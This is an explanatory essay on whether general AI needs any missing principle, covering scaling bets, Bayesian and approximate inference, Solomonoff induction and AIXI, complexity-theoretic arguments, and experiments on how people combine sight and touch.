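# Is intelligence one approximate computation? The hypothesis that no ingredient is missing, and what it implies for AI progress

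## What does it mean to say that no ingredient of intelligence is missing?

The no-missing-ingredient hypothesis is the view that AI researchers already have, at least in outline, every principle that a generally intelligent machine needs. An ingredient is a principle or mechanism that present AI systems lack and without which more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering would never produce general intelligence. General intelligence here means the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at least as well as they do it. Many who hold this view also think that humans, animals and AI systems all compute feasible approximations to one ideal calculation, and differ in computing power, experience and the shortcuts they have acquired. That is a separate idea, though people often treat the two as one.

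Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Scaling up a system means giving it more parameters, data and compute.

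### A bet about pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked DALL-E 2, an OpenAI network that turns written descriptions into pictures, for a green table holding a blue cube, with a red sphere on top of the cube and a yellow pyramid to its right. DALL-E 2 could not follow the instruction. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor thought the errors had a more basic cause, the lack of an internal model of the world, and the two bet $100. They agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, some system could get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

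*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the scores. DALL-E 2 got none of the five; in many of its pictures the astronaut wore the lipstick. Google's Imagen got one in September 2022 (Alexander had claimed three, but outside evaluators overruled him). DALL-E 3 got two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five, each on the first try.

Alexander won the bet, but it is unclear whether the later systems acquired a model of the world through training or drew the pictures without one. Either way, nobody had to discover a missing principle first, at least for these five pictures. GPT-4o also differs from DALL-E 2 in design, so the result does not show that size alone produced the improvement. DALL-E 2 refined an image out of noise, while GPT-4o builds one up piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander combined many conditions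 (a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth). He attributes this to something like limited working memory, which he considers a difference of degree.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the other side of the same dispute over language models, which are networks trained to continue text. He and his collaborator Ernest Davis published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander retested these questions on a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and by Alexander's count four and a half of the six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that his argument had never depended on the examples. Particular errors go away,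 he wrote, but "a lack of cognitive models of the world" remains. He also passed on a good objection from Davis, that Alexander had retested only questions the older version had failed, so he could not have noticed if the newer one failed questions the older one got right. Marcus has kept this view, and in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) he argued that pure scaling had failed to produce general AI.

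Neither a system's failure nor its repair shows whether an ingredient of intelligence is missing. Alexander illustrates the problem with repairs using the early chatbot ELIZA, which would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. Its makers could have fixed that in a year without bringing ELIZA any closer to thinking. To illustrate the problem with failures, Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) reports putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child answering a handful of questions is only an anecdote, but it is enough to show that wrong answers don't prove an ingredient is missing, since the child was not missing any part of the brain.

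In his earlier reply, Marcus had also offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4, the next model, within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Two people can therefore expect the same failures next year and still disagree about whether an ingredient is missing. The question is whether those failures would persist however much compute, data and engineering were added, which is why the definition contains the word "never".

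### Inference, with a worked case

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in the light of it, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. Inference is the step from what the agent has observed to what it has not. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far an observation ought to shift a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

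where P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence (the prior) and P(H | E) the probability after it (the posterior).

Suppose that 1% of the people who come for routine screening have a certain disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. The rule puts the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease at 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99), which is 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of a thousand people screened, ten have the disease and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so only nine of about 98 positive results are correct.

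With two hypotheses, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. But an agent in the real world faces an astronomical number of hypotheses, and no physical system can perform exact inference, which means computing the full probability of every one of them. The agent has to use approximate inference instead, which is any procedure that needs less computation and whose output is close, in some stated sense, to the exact answer.

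A heuristic also takes little computation, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. A doctor might follow the rule "after one positive test, assume a false alarm and test again". This rule is sound in the screening programme, but bad in a clinic where half the patients are ill, because there the same positive result means a 91% chance of disease. A mind or network that does approximate inference differs from one that only has a large stock of such rules in what happens when the situation changes.

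### Three claims that travel together

The no-missing-ingredient hypothesis is distinct from two related claims. The common-computation claim is that all intelligent agents, natural and artificial, approximate the same ideal inference and choice. The sufficiency-of-scale claim is that known methods, with more compute and data, are enough for general AI.

Different agents could compute quite different things even if no ingredient is missing. Alexander allows for this in his reply to Marcus, where he writes that perhaps language models "really aren't doing the same thing humans do" but their own method turns out to be powerful anyway.

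The common-computation claim can also be true while an ingredient is missing. Imagine a system that weighs evidence almost perfectly within one conversation but forgets all of it afterwards. Within the conversation, it approximates the same ideal as a person does. But if lasting memory needed a mechanism nobody has thought of, and no amount of compute could replace that mechanism, the system would still lack an ingredient, and scale would not be sufficient to supply it.

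Having all the principles does not mean that scale is enough. Engineers may still have to choose better training tasks, connect the network to tools and memory, and combine known parts in ways that nobody has yet made work. Alexander's forecasts from 2022 illustrate the difference. He gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted general AI would descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning (training of many-layered neural networks) behind GPT-3. He gave only a 40% chance that it would involve no further paradigm shift beyond basics such as sensors and a longer attention window.

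If scale is sufficient, then by definition no ingredient is missing. But scale could be insufficient when no ingredient is missing, so even good evidence that scaling alone has stalled would not refute the no-missing-ingredient hypothesis.

### The same computation at what level?

The phrase "the same computation" is ambiguous. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and the representations it uses. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure.

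The screening case has all three levels. At the computational level, the problem is to find the probability of illness given a positive test. At the algorithmic level, one can solve it in several ways: put the numbers into the formula, count cases among an imaginary thousand people, or multiply the prior odds of 1 to 99 by ten (90% divided by 9%) to get 10 to 99. At the implementation level, one could carry out any of these methods with a pencil, a chip or, with practice, a brain.

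So the common-computation claim may be true at the computational level and false at the algorithmic one. Alexander makes the claim at the computational level. In his view, humans have a model of the world only in the sense that their messy thought patterns, when they perform well, approximate a clean mathematical formalism. This is a weaker claim than saying that brains and networks follow the same steps, and therefore easier to defend. Two systems can reach the same answer even if one needs ten thousand times as much data, and if an ingredient is missing, it could easily be what accounts for that difference.

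### Who thinks what

There are at least three ways to hold that nothing is missing, and they do not sit well together.

The most direct meaning is that intelligence is one general learning method, and that more of it makes a more intelligent creature. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) argues from neuroscience that the brain is such a learner. On this account, evolution supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and experience fills in nearly everything else. Cannell takes the success of deep learning as a sign that simple designs combined with general learning are a path to general AI, and perhaps the only one.

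Another way is to specify the ideal and leave the methods open. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, holds that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must contain some process with a roughly Bayesian structure, however well disguised. This is nearly a pure form of the common-computation claim, but it supports the no-missing-ingredient hypothesis less than it seems to. Yudkowsky warns that knowing *that* a piece of thinking is Bayesian, without knowing *how*, is at best a hint at an answer. Someone trying to build a mind with only that hint might still lack the mechanism.

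The many-heuristics view reverses both of these. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and replies: "The trick is that there is no trick." He says the power of a mind comes from many different imperfect methods that check one another and take over when one fails. He had learned this from hard experience. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts how Minsky and Seymour Papert spent several years in the 1960s working on a robot that was to copy structures made of children's building blocks. It took hundreds of small programs, and no single method ever worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

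The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. He argues that most progress in any field is the sum of many small gains. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in their late 2008 debate on the future of AI, and it was one of the main points of dispute.

Minsky's view only partly supports scaling up a network, though. If intelligence is a thousand methods with no master principle, a machine that has two hundred of them still lacks eight hundred. Those methods are a missing ingredient if people have to work out how to build and organise them, but not if training can produce them unaided. Minsky did not expect one uniform learning process to do that.

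The denials also come in three kinds:

- Some think that there is an undiscovered core, a fairly simple general method of learning and reasoning that brains have and present AI lacks.
- Others point to particular absent faculties, as Marcus does with models of the world, or as the roboticist Nicholas Roy did in CBMM's *Panel Discussion* (2020), held at an MIT centre for the study of intelligence, when he listed learning from very few examples, generalising beyond the training data, reasoning at several levels of abstraction, recognising mortal danger, and curiosity.
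- A few hold that minds depend on something no computation can supply, a position that *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares with Lord Kelvin's belief that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any science of his day.

Roy's list shows how small the difference between the camps can be. He saw no fundamental reason why machines could not do the things on it. Learning from few examples might need only a different inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others), and curiosity only a different loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Designers of neural networks routinely adjust both. Roy's gaps are engineering problems if designers can find the right settings by trying known kinds, but they are a missing ingredient if the right bias is of a kind nobody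 has imagined.

### Secret sauce, missing gears and plain improvements

People who forecast AI discuss this in terms of a "secret sauce" or a "missing gear". *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on an AI safety wiki, uses the phrase for a cluster of disagreements: whether progress comes in a few large lumps, whether intelligence is simple and has a core people can understand, and whether it is one technology, like a car, or an umbrella term for many, like a city. Believers in a secret sauce think that progress is lumpy and that intelligence is simple and understandable, and they expect the final piece to be a big breakthrough. A missing gear, by contrast, is a final, minor design change that makes everything already in place start to work.

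Neither "secret sauce" nor "missing gear" means quite the same as "ingredient". As the wiki page points out, researchers might already have found the secret sauce. Someone who thinks they have, as Cannell nearly does, believes both that intelligence has a simple core and that no ingredient is missing. Even a tiny missing gear counts as an ingredient if ordinary tinkering would never find it, but not if tinkering would find it in a few years.

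The same test applies to improvements in general. A new training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute may be worth billions of dollars and bring general AI years closer, but it is not an ingredient, because ten times the compute would have done the same job without it. The test is less clear at the extremes. By the same reasoning, a method that cut compute by a factor of a trillion would not be an ingredient either, but nobody will ever have a trillion times the compute to use instead. So "never" in the definition has to mean never with any amount of compute that someone could actually afford, and that limit depends on how fast hardware and budgets grow.

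## What computation are all agents said to approximate, and can it be approximated?

Bayes' rule alone is not enough to define the ideal computation that all agents are said to approximate. An agent can use the rule to revise its probabilities, but the rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how probable each one is at the start. In the screening example, someone had already counted how many people have the disease. An agent in an unfamiliar world has no such figures, so it needs a prior over everything that might be going on.

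### Prediction by every program at once

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. His ideal agent watches a stream of zeros and ones and has to predict the next symbol. (One can code text, pictures and sounds in this form, so the restriction costs little.) Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream, and the agent considers every possible program. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ(q), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out. The probability of seeing a string x is then

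M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over all programs q whose output begins with x

and the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the agent has seen 0101010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit this sequence. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, so its next symbol is 0. The other is 15 bits long and prints only 1s after the tenth symbol. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−15, so the shorter program counts 32 times as much as the longer one, and the agent gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, and 1 the remaining 3%.

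The method learns quickly. Suppose the shortest program that generates the stream has 1,000 bits. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and the surviving weight never falls below 2^−1000 because this program never drops out. Each time the agent bets on the wrong symbol, at least half of the surviving weight disappears, so the agent makes at most 1,000 mistakes however long the stream goes on.

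No computer can carry this out. To find M(x), we have to know which programs will eventually print x, but some programs run for a very long time without printing anything. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether such a program will ever finish. If we run all programs for longer and longer, the estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but we can't tell how close it is.

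The weights also depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) explains why theorists usually ignore this. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters the measured complexity of every stream by at most a constant. If the translation program takes 300 bits, the limit on mistakes rises by at most 300. That hardly matters over a billion observations, but it may be decisive over fifty. Someone could design a universal machine on which an implausible theory, such as that the stream will turn to ones tomorrow, has a two-bit program.

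### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's agent only watches. Marcus Hutter added choice, and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number such as +1 for winning a game of chess. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

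The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, and it adds up the weights of all programs q that, run on the reference machine U, would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at step m. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead, much as a chess program does, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that starts the best plan.

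Shane Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on the same foundation:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of acting, μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. An agent that can only play chess earns reward in very few of these environments, so it gets a low score. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. But no procedure can compute K, because finding the shortest program would require solving Turing's halting problem, so nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a machine. AIXI is also uncomputable, and Hutter calls it more a definition than an algorithm.

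The choice of reference machine matters more for agents than for predictors, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. If an agent's prior puts enough weight on the theory that any movement brings disaster, it will sit still forever and never find out that the theory is false. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of machine make AIXI behave this badly, and that on a suitably chosen machine almost any computable way of acting comes close to the top score. Each reference machine therefore defines a different ideal, and two agents could approximate different ideals and disagree about nearly everything they have not yet seen. So the claim that all agents approximate the *same* ideal also requires them to have similar priors, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

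Hutter thinks researchers can regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations" of his theory, AIXI, just as many limited theories in physics approximate a deeper one. His best evidence in 2012 was MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. To make the calculation feasible, its designers replaced the set of all programs with models that predict from the recent past, and considered a sample of possible futures instead of all of them. Deriving the program from AIXI does not by itself show that it behaves like AIXI outside small games.

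### Why small worlds are already too large

Exact inference can fail even when it considers a fixed list of hypotheses instead of every possible program. Thirty yes-or-no variables (such as whether a patient smokes, has a fever or has been vaccinated) have 2^30 joint states, about a billion, and a laptop can add up their probabilities. Three hundred such variables have 2^300 joint states, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A general method that has to visit every state will never finish. Statisticians have two main ways to avoid summing over every state.

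The older way is sampling. A program draws states at random, with likelier states coming up more often, and counts the results instead of working out the probability of every state. If the patient is ill in 70 of 100 independent draws, the program estimates a 70% chance of illness, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. This error does not depend on how many variables there are. The difficulty is drawing from a distribution nobody can compute. In 1953, physicists led by Nicholas Metropolis found a solution. The program starts in any state, proposes a small change such as flipping one variable, and compares the probabilities of the two states. If the new state is likelier, the program moves there, and if it is a third as likely, the program moves there one time in three. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the sum over all states, which is too large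 to compute, cancels out. After enough steps, the fraction of steps spent in each state is close to that state's probability.

"Enough" may be a very long time, however. When two very different explanations both fit the data and everything between them fits badly, the program can get stuck near one and take very long to reach the other. Sampling is neither always harder nor always easier than calculation. Princeton's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can efficiently sample some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute.

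Variational inference turns the sum into a search. One picks a family of simple distributions q over the hypotheses and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. This seems to require knowing the posterior, but for any q at all,

log P(E) ≥ Σ_H q(H) log [P(H, E) / q(H)]

where P(H, E) is the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together. The gap between the two sides is a measure of how far q is from the posterior, and it is zero only when they are equal. A program can therefore improve q by raising the right-hand side, which it can evaluate without ever knowing the left.

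We can check this on the earlier screening example, where the posterior is known. The probability of a positive test was 0.0981, and its natural logarithm is −2.32. A q that puts illness at 50% makes the right-hand side −2.87. Ignoring the test and staying at the prior of 1% gives −2.38, and the correct posterior of about 9% gives exactly −2.32. With hundreds of variables, the program usually has to choose q from a family that treats them as independent, so q cannot capture how they depend on each other. For example, no such distribution can express that either the cat or the dog broke a vase, but not both.

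### How good does an approximation have to be?

Some psychologists have proposed that people decide using very few samples, perhaps only one. This may be a sensible way to think. Suppose the evidence gives option A a 70% chance of being correct and option B a 30% chance. An ideal agent always picks A and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample and follows it picks A 70% of the time, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it draws three samples and follows the majority, it picks A 78.4% of the time and is right 61% of the time. With five samples, its accuracy rises to about 63%.

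So the extra samples improve accuracy very little. If each sample takes a second and carrying out the decision takes another second, an agent that takes one sample averages 0.58 correct choices every two seconds. An agent that takes three averages 0.61 every four seconds, so the one-sample agent makes nearly twice as many correct choices in the same time. If carrying out the decision takes a minute, thinking time matters less and five samples work best.

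A resource-rational agent uses whichever procedure its hardware can run that has the highest expected benefit, after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation used. This standard is attractive because a real agent could meet it, but it changes what "approximate" means. An agent that is right 58% of the time when 70% was possible can meet the standard without being especially close to exact inference. If approximation means only meeting this standard, a rule of thumb that never represents a probability could qualify too, and the claim that all agents approximate one computation would no longer rule out the view that intelligence is a collection of many heuristics.

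### Approximation is hard as well

In the stricter sense of "approximate", the output has to be close to the exact answer. Sampling and variational methods often achieve this in practice. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that cognitive scientists are wrong to infer from this, as some have, that Bayesian theories of the mind don't require too much computation.

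One example is the search for the most probable explanation. Given a set of hypotheses, some observations and a network of probabilities connecting them, the task is to find the most probable way to label each hypothesis true or false. This problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving every case would also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic for which nobody has found an efficient method. A method is efficient, or tractable, if its running time grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, however low.

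Kwisthout (2015) argues in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that finding a "close" answer is also intractable in general under four other meanings of the word. These cover answers that are nearly as probable as the best one, that agree with it on most hypotheses, that rank among the top few, or that a randomised method can be expected to get right. Estimating the probabilities themselves is hard too. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate estimates in 1993, according to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*.

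A problem that is NP-hard in general has some cases on which every known method is slow, but the cases an agent meets may be easy. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't deny that minds approximate Bayesian inference, but they argue that approximation alone cannot make it tractable and that a theorist has to say what makes the cases easy.

One such property is low tree width. A network can be drawn with a dot for each variable and a line between any two that directly depend on each other. Tree width is roughly the number of variables one must hold fixed at once to split the network into separate parts. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, fixing a single variable separates everything before it from everything after it. A program can therefore work along the chain using a table of four numbers for each neighbouring pair. For three hundred variables,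 that is about 1,200 numbers instead of 2 × 10^90. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, points out that exact inference is tractable whenever the tree width is small and each variable has few possible values.

These results narrow the common-computation claim but don't refute it. If minds and machines approximate ideal inference, they do so only on problems whose structure makes approximation tractable, and two agents may be good at exploiting different kinds of structure. The results don't favour the many-heuristics view either, because theories that build a mind out of heuristics also become intractable when extended beyond toy problems.

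### A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned?

Iris van Rooij has since co-written a much more ambitious argument of this type. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any practical amount of time. If the proof is correct, the sufficiency-of-scale claim is false, whether or not the other two claims are true.

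"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program must fit into a given amount of memory, but it only has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she only has to succeed some of the time. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning, and its theorem is that the problem is intractable.

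The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Given samples of paired data, x and y, the task is to tell whether a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the samples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and test the program it produces on new samples. A perfect predictor exists if the program beats chance, and doesn't if repeated attempts all fail. This would solve the problem efficiently, which is impossible, so no such learning method can exist.

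In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap in the proof where it substitutes the puzzle's data for human data. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method samples from an arbitrary source, and a method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those. Guerzhoy thinks the proof shows only that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern that some efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

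He supports this with a reduction to absurdity. Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures, leaves every step valid, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to label those photographs. Yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same argument would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He also notes that solving logical formulas is NP-hard in general, but formulas of certain kinds are easy.

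A defender might reply that human behaviour contains the hard cases, since people can carry out any algorithm, even one that encrypts a message. Guerzhoy answers that people use pen and paper for such algorithms, which may be easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could succeed, but that failure would have nothing to do with intelligence.

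The dispute depends on one premise, that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest source of data anyone could construct. Van Rooij and colleagues don't establish this premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. They set such a low standard for success that, if the premise were true, a learner should be unable to do even slightly better than chance in situations of realistic complexity. But language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance, even after many pages of context. Children also learn to talk and behave like the people around them. Because children start with an evolved brain, this shows that a learner with the right built-in preferences can do it, but not that a blank learner could.

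So the theorem gives no reason to think that general AI is either impossible or near. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved that general AI is possible, and that engineers may never find suitable inductive biases for it. Complexity theory has therefore not settled whether an ingredient is missing. The paper's conclusion is still cited as an established result. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats it, and *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes it as a proof, even while arguing that recent AI systems do reason in their own way.

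### One learner for many subjects

A second mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, explains why a learner needs an inductive bias. For example, a learner might see the colours of three objects and have to guess the colour of a fourth, where each object is either red or blue. Of the 16 ways to colour the four objects, exactly two match the three colours the learner sees, one with a red fourth object and one with a blue one. Averaged over all 16, every rule for guessing is therefore right half the time, even always guessing against the obvious pattern. More generally, David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen.

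The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, treating each as equally likely, and nearly all of these problems are noise. For example, thirty binary variables have about a billion possible states. Of all the ways to assign yes or no to each state, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full billion-entry list. The rest have practically no pattern to learn. People often cite the theorem as a reason to think that each subject needs its own specially designed learner, which would support the many-heuristics view, but the theorem does not apply to a world where patterns are common.

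Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this reply in 2023 and tested it on neural networks. They argued that real data are far simpler than randomly chosen data, meaning that they have shorter descriptions, and that networks are biased towards the same kind of simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated subjects, and that even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences. One learner with a bias towards simplicity, of which Solomonoff's prior is the purest form, could therefore do well in many subjects.

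This is a good answer to the theorem, but it shows only that a general learner can exist, not that it learns quickly. Specialised biases still help. For example, image networks learn more easily when their design reflects facts about pictures, such as that a cat shifted to the left is still a cat.

### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Solomonoff's theory fits in a page or two, but no computer can run it. Legg proved that no computable method can be both short and nearly as powerful. So even if simplicity is the right bias, a program that exploits it to learn almost anything cannot itself be simple.

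For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor, print the opposite of each prediction, and feed that symbol back to the predictor to get the next prediction. The predictor is wrong about every symbol in the resulting stream. The program is little more than a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the stream is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every stream with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits itself, even with unlimited data and computing time.

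Legg also showed that such powerful predictors exist, but that mathematics is of limited use in finding them. Beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of reference machine and axioms, no one can prove that any particular predictor has the required power, even when it does. He concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

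Despite this result, one short and general algorithm does exist for practical purposes. The same paper shows that a single short predictor learns every stream whose nth symbol some program can reach in fewer than 2^n steps. The streams that require a complicated predictor all take longer than that to generate, so they can need more than 10^30 steps by the hundredth symbol. People and machines are unlikely to have to predict anything produced by a process that slow.

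The predictor works by brute force. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows one that fits. After a hundred symbols, this takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, far more than any computer could ever run. Legg's theorems do not settle whether a predictor could be short, general and also fast. They are also not evidence against a short learning program that becomes complicated by absorbing data. In Legg's sense, a trained network is a complicated predictor even if the code that trained it is short, because its parameters contain a lot of information from its training data.

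## Do human and animal minds approximate inference, and could evidence show that they do not?

The claim that minds approximate ideal inference is easiest to test where scientists can calculate the ideal answer and compare it with what people do, as they can in many cases of perception. For example, someone who holds a cup while looking at it has two slightly inaccurate estimates of its size, one from sight and one from touch, and there is a best way to combine them.

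### Sight and touch

Suppose a bar looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high. The standard deviation of the errors (roughly, their typical size) is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the person had no earlier idea of the height, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average of the two measurements. Each sense's weight is proportional to its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Sight has a reliability of 1 and touch 1/4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The best estimate is 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 51 = 55 mm.

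The variance of this estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Sight alone has a variance of 1, so adding even the less precise sense improves the estimate. A plain average of the two would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using sight alone.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, at Berkeley, published an experiment on whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people judged the height of a virtual bar. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through two robotic devices that pushed back against the index finger and thumb. The experimenters could therefore blur the picture by shifting the dots at random, and make the bar feel up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it looked.

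They first measured each sense alone. People saw or felt two bars for a second each and chose the taller. By touch, the bars had to differ by about 8.5% of their height for people to choose correctly 84% of the time. By sight, they had to differ by 4% with a clean picture and 20% with the noisiest. Under the formula, these thresholds give sight a weight of about 82% with the clean picture and 15% with the noisiest.

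Then people used both senses together. When the bar looked one height and felt another, they perceived a height close to the formula's answer, which moved towards the felt height as the picture got worse. They could also detect smaller differences in height than with one sense alone, and the improvement was about as large as the formula predicted. None of the four people realised that the two heights disagreed.

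This is strong evidence because Ernst and Banks took the weights from trials that used only one sense, so they had nothing left to adjust afterwards. The noise also changed at random from trial to trial, so people had to set new weights within a second. A fixed heuristic such as "trust your eyes" would have failed on the noisy pictures.

But the brain could do this without calculating variances. Ernst and Banks suggested a mechanism in which each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear picture produces a sharp peak of activity across the neurons for sight, and a noisy one produces a broad hump. If the brain multiplies this pattern point by point with the pattern for touch, the combined peak is closer to the sharper of the two. In Marr's terms, Bayes' rule would describe what the brain computes, and multiplication would be the procedure it uses.

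Some animals have this ability too. Yong Gu and colleagues reported in 2008 that monkeys combine sight with their sense of balance near-optimally when judging which direction they are moving in.

### Where people fall short

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018), however, reviews eight classes of perceptual decisions, including cue combination, in which people do worse than an ideal observer. In one experiment on locating things by sight and sound, people treated sight as more reliable than it was. In several others, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children do not combine the senses optimally until they are around ten. The near-optimal results mostly come from trained observers who complete many trials with cues that nearly agree, and researchers who expect optimal behaviour may underreport failures.

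Group averages can also hide individual errors. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person showed a statistically significant bias towards one answer. Different people favoured different answers, so a study of this kind that reports only group averages can make people look close to optimal when many of them are not. But a significant bias may be small. Over 480 trials, someone who gives one answer 55% of the time instead of 50% counts as significantly biased but loses very little accuracy.

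Other losses are larger. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments with more than two possible answers and found that most sensory information never reached the decision stage. Everyday perception nearly always involves more than two possibilities, so the usual two-choice experiments may overstate how well the brain uses sensory information.

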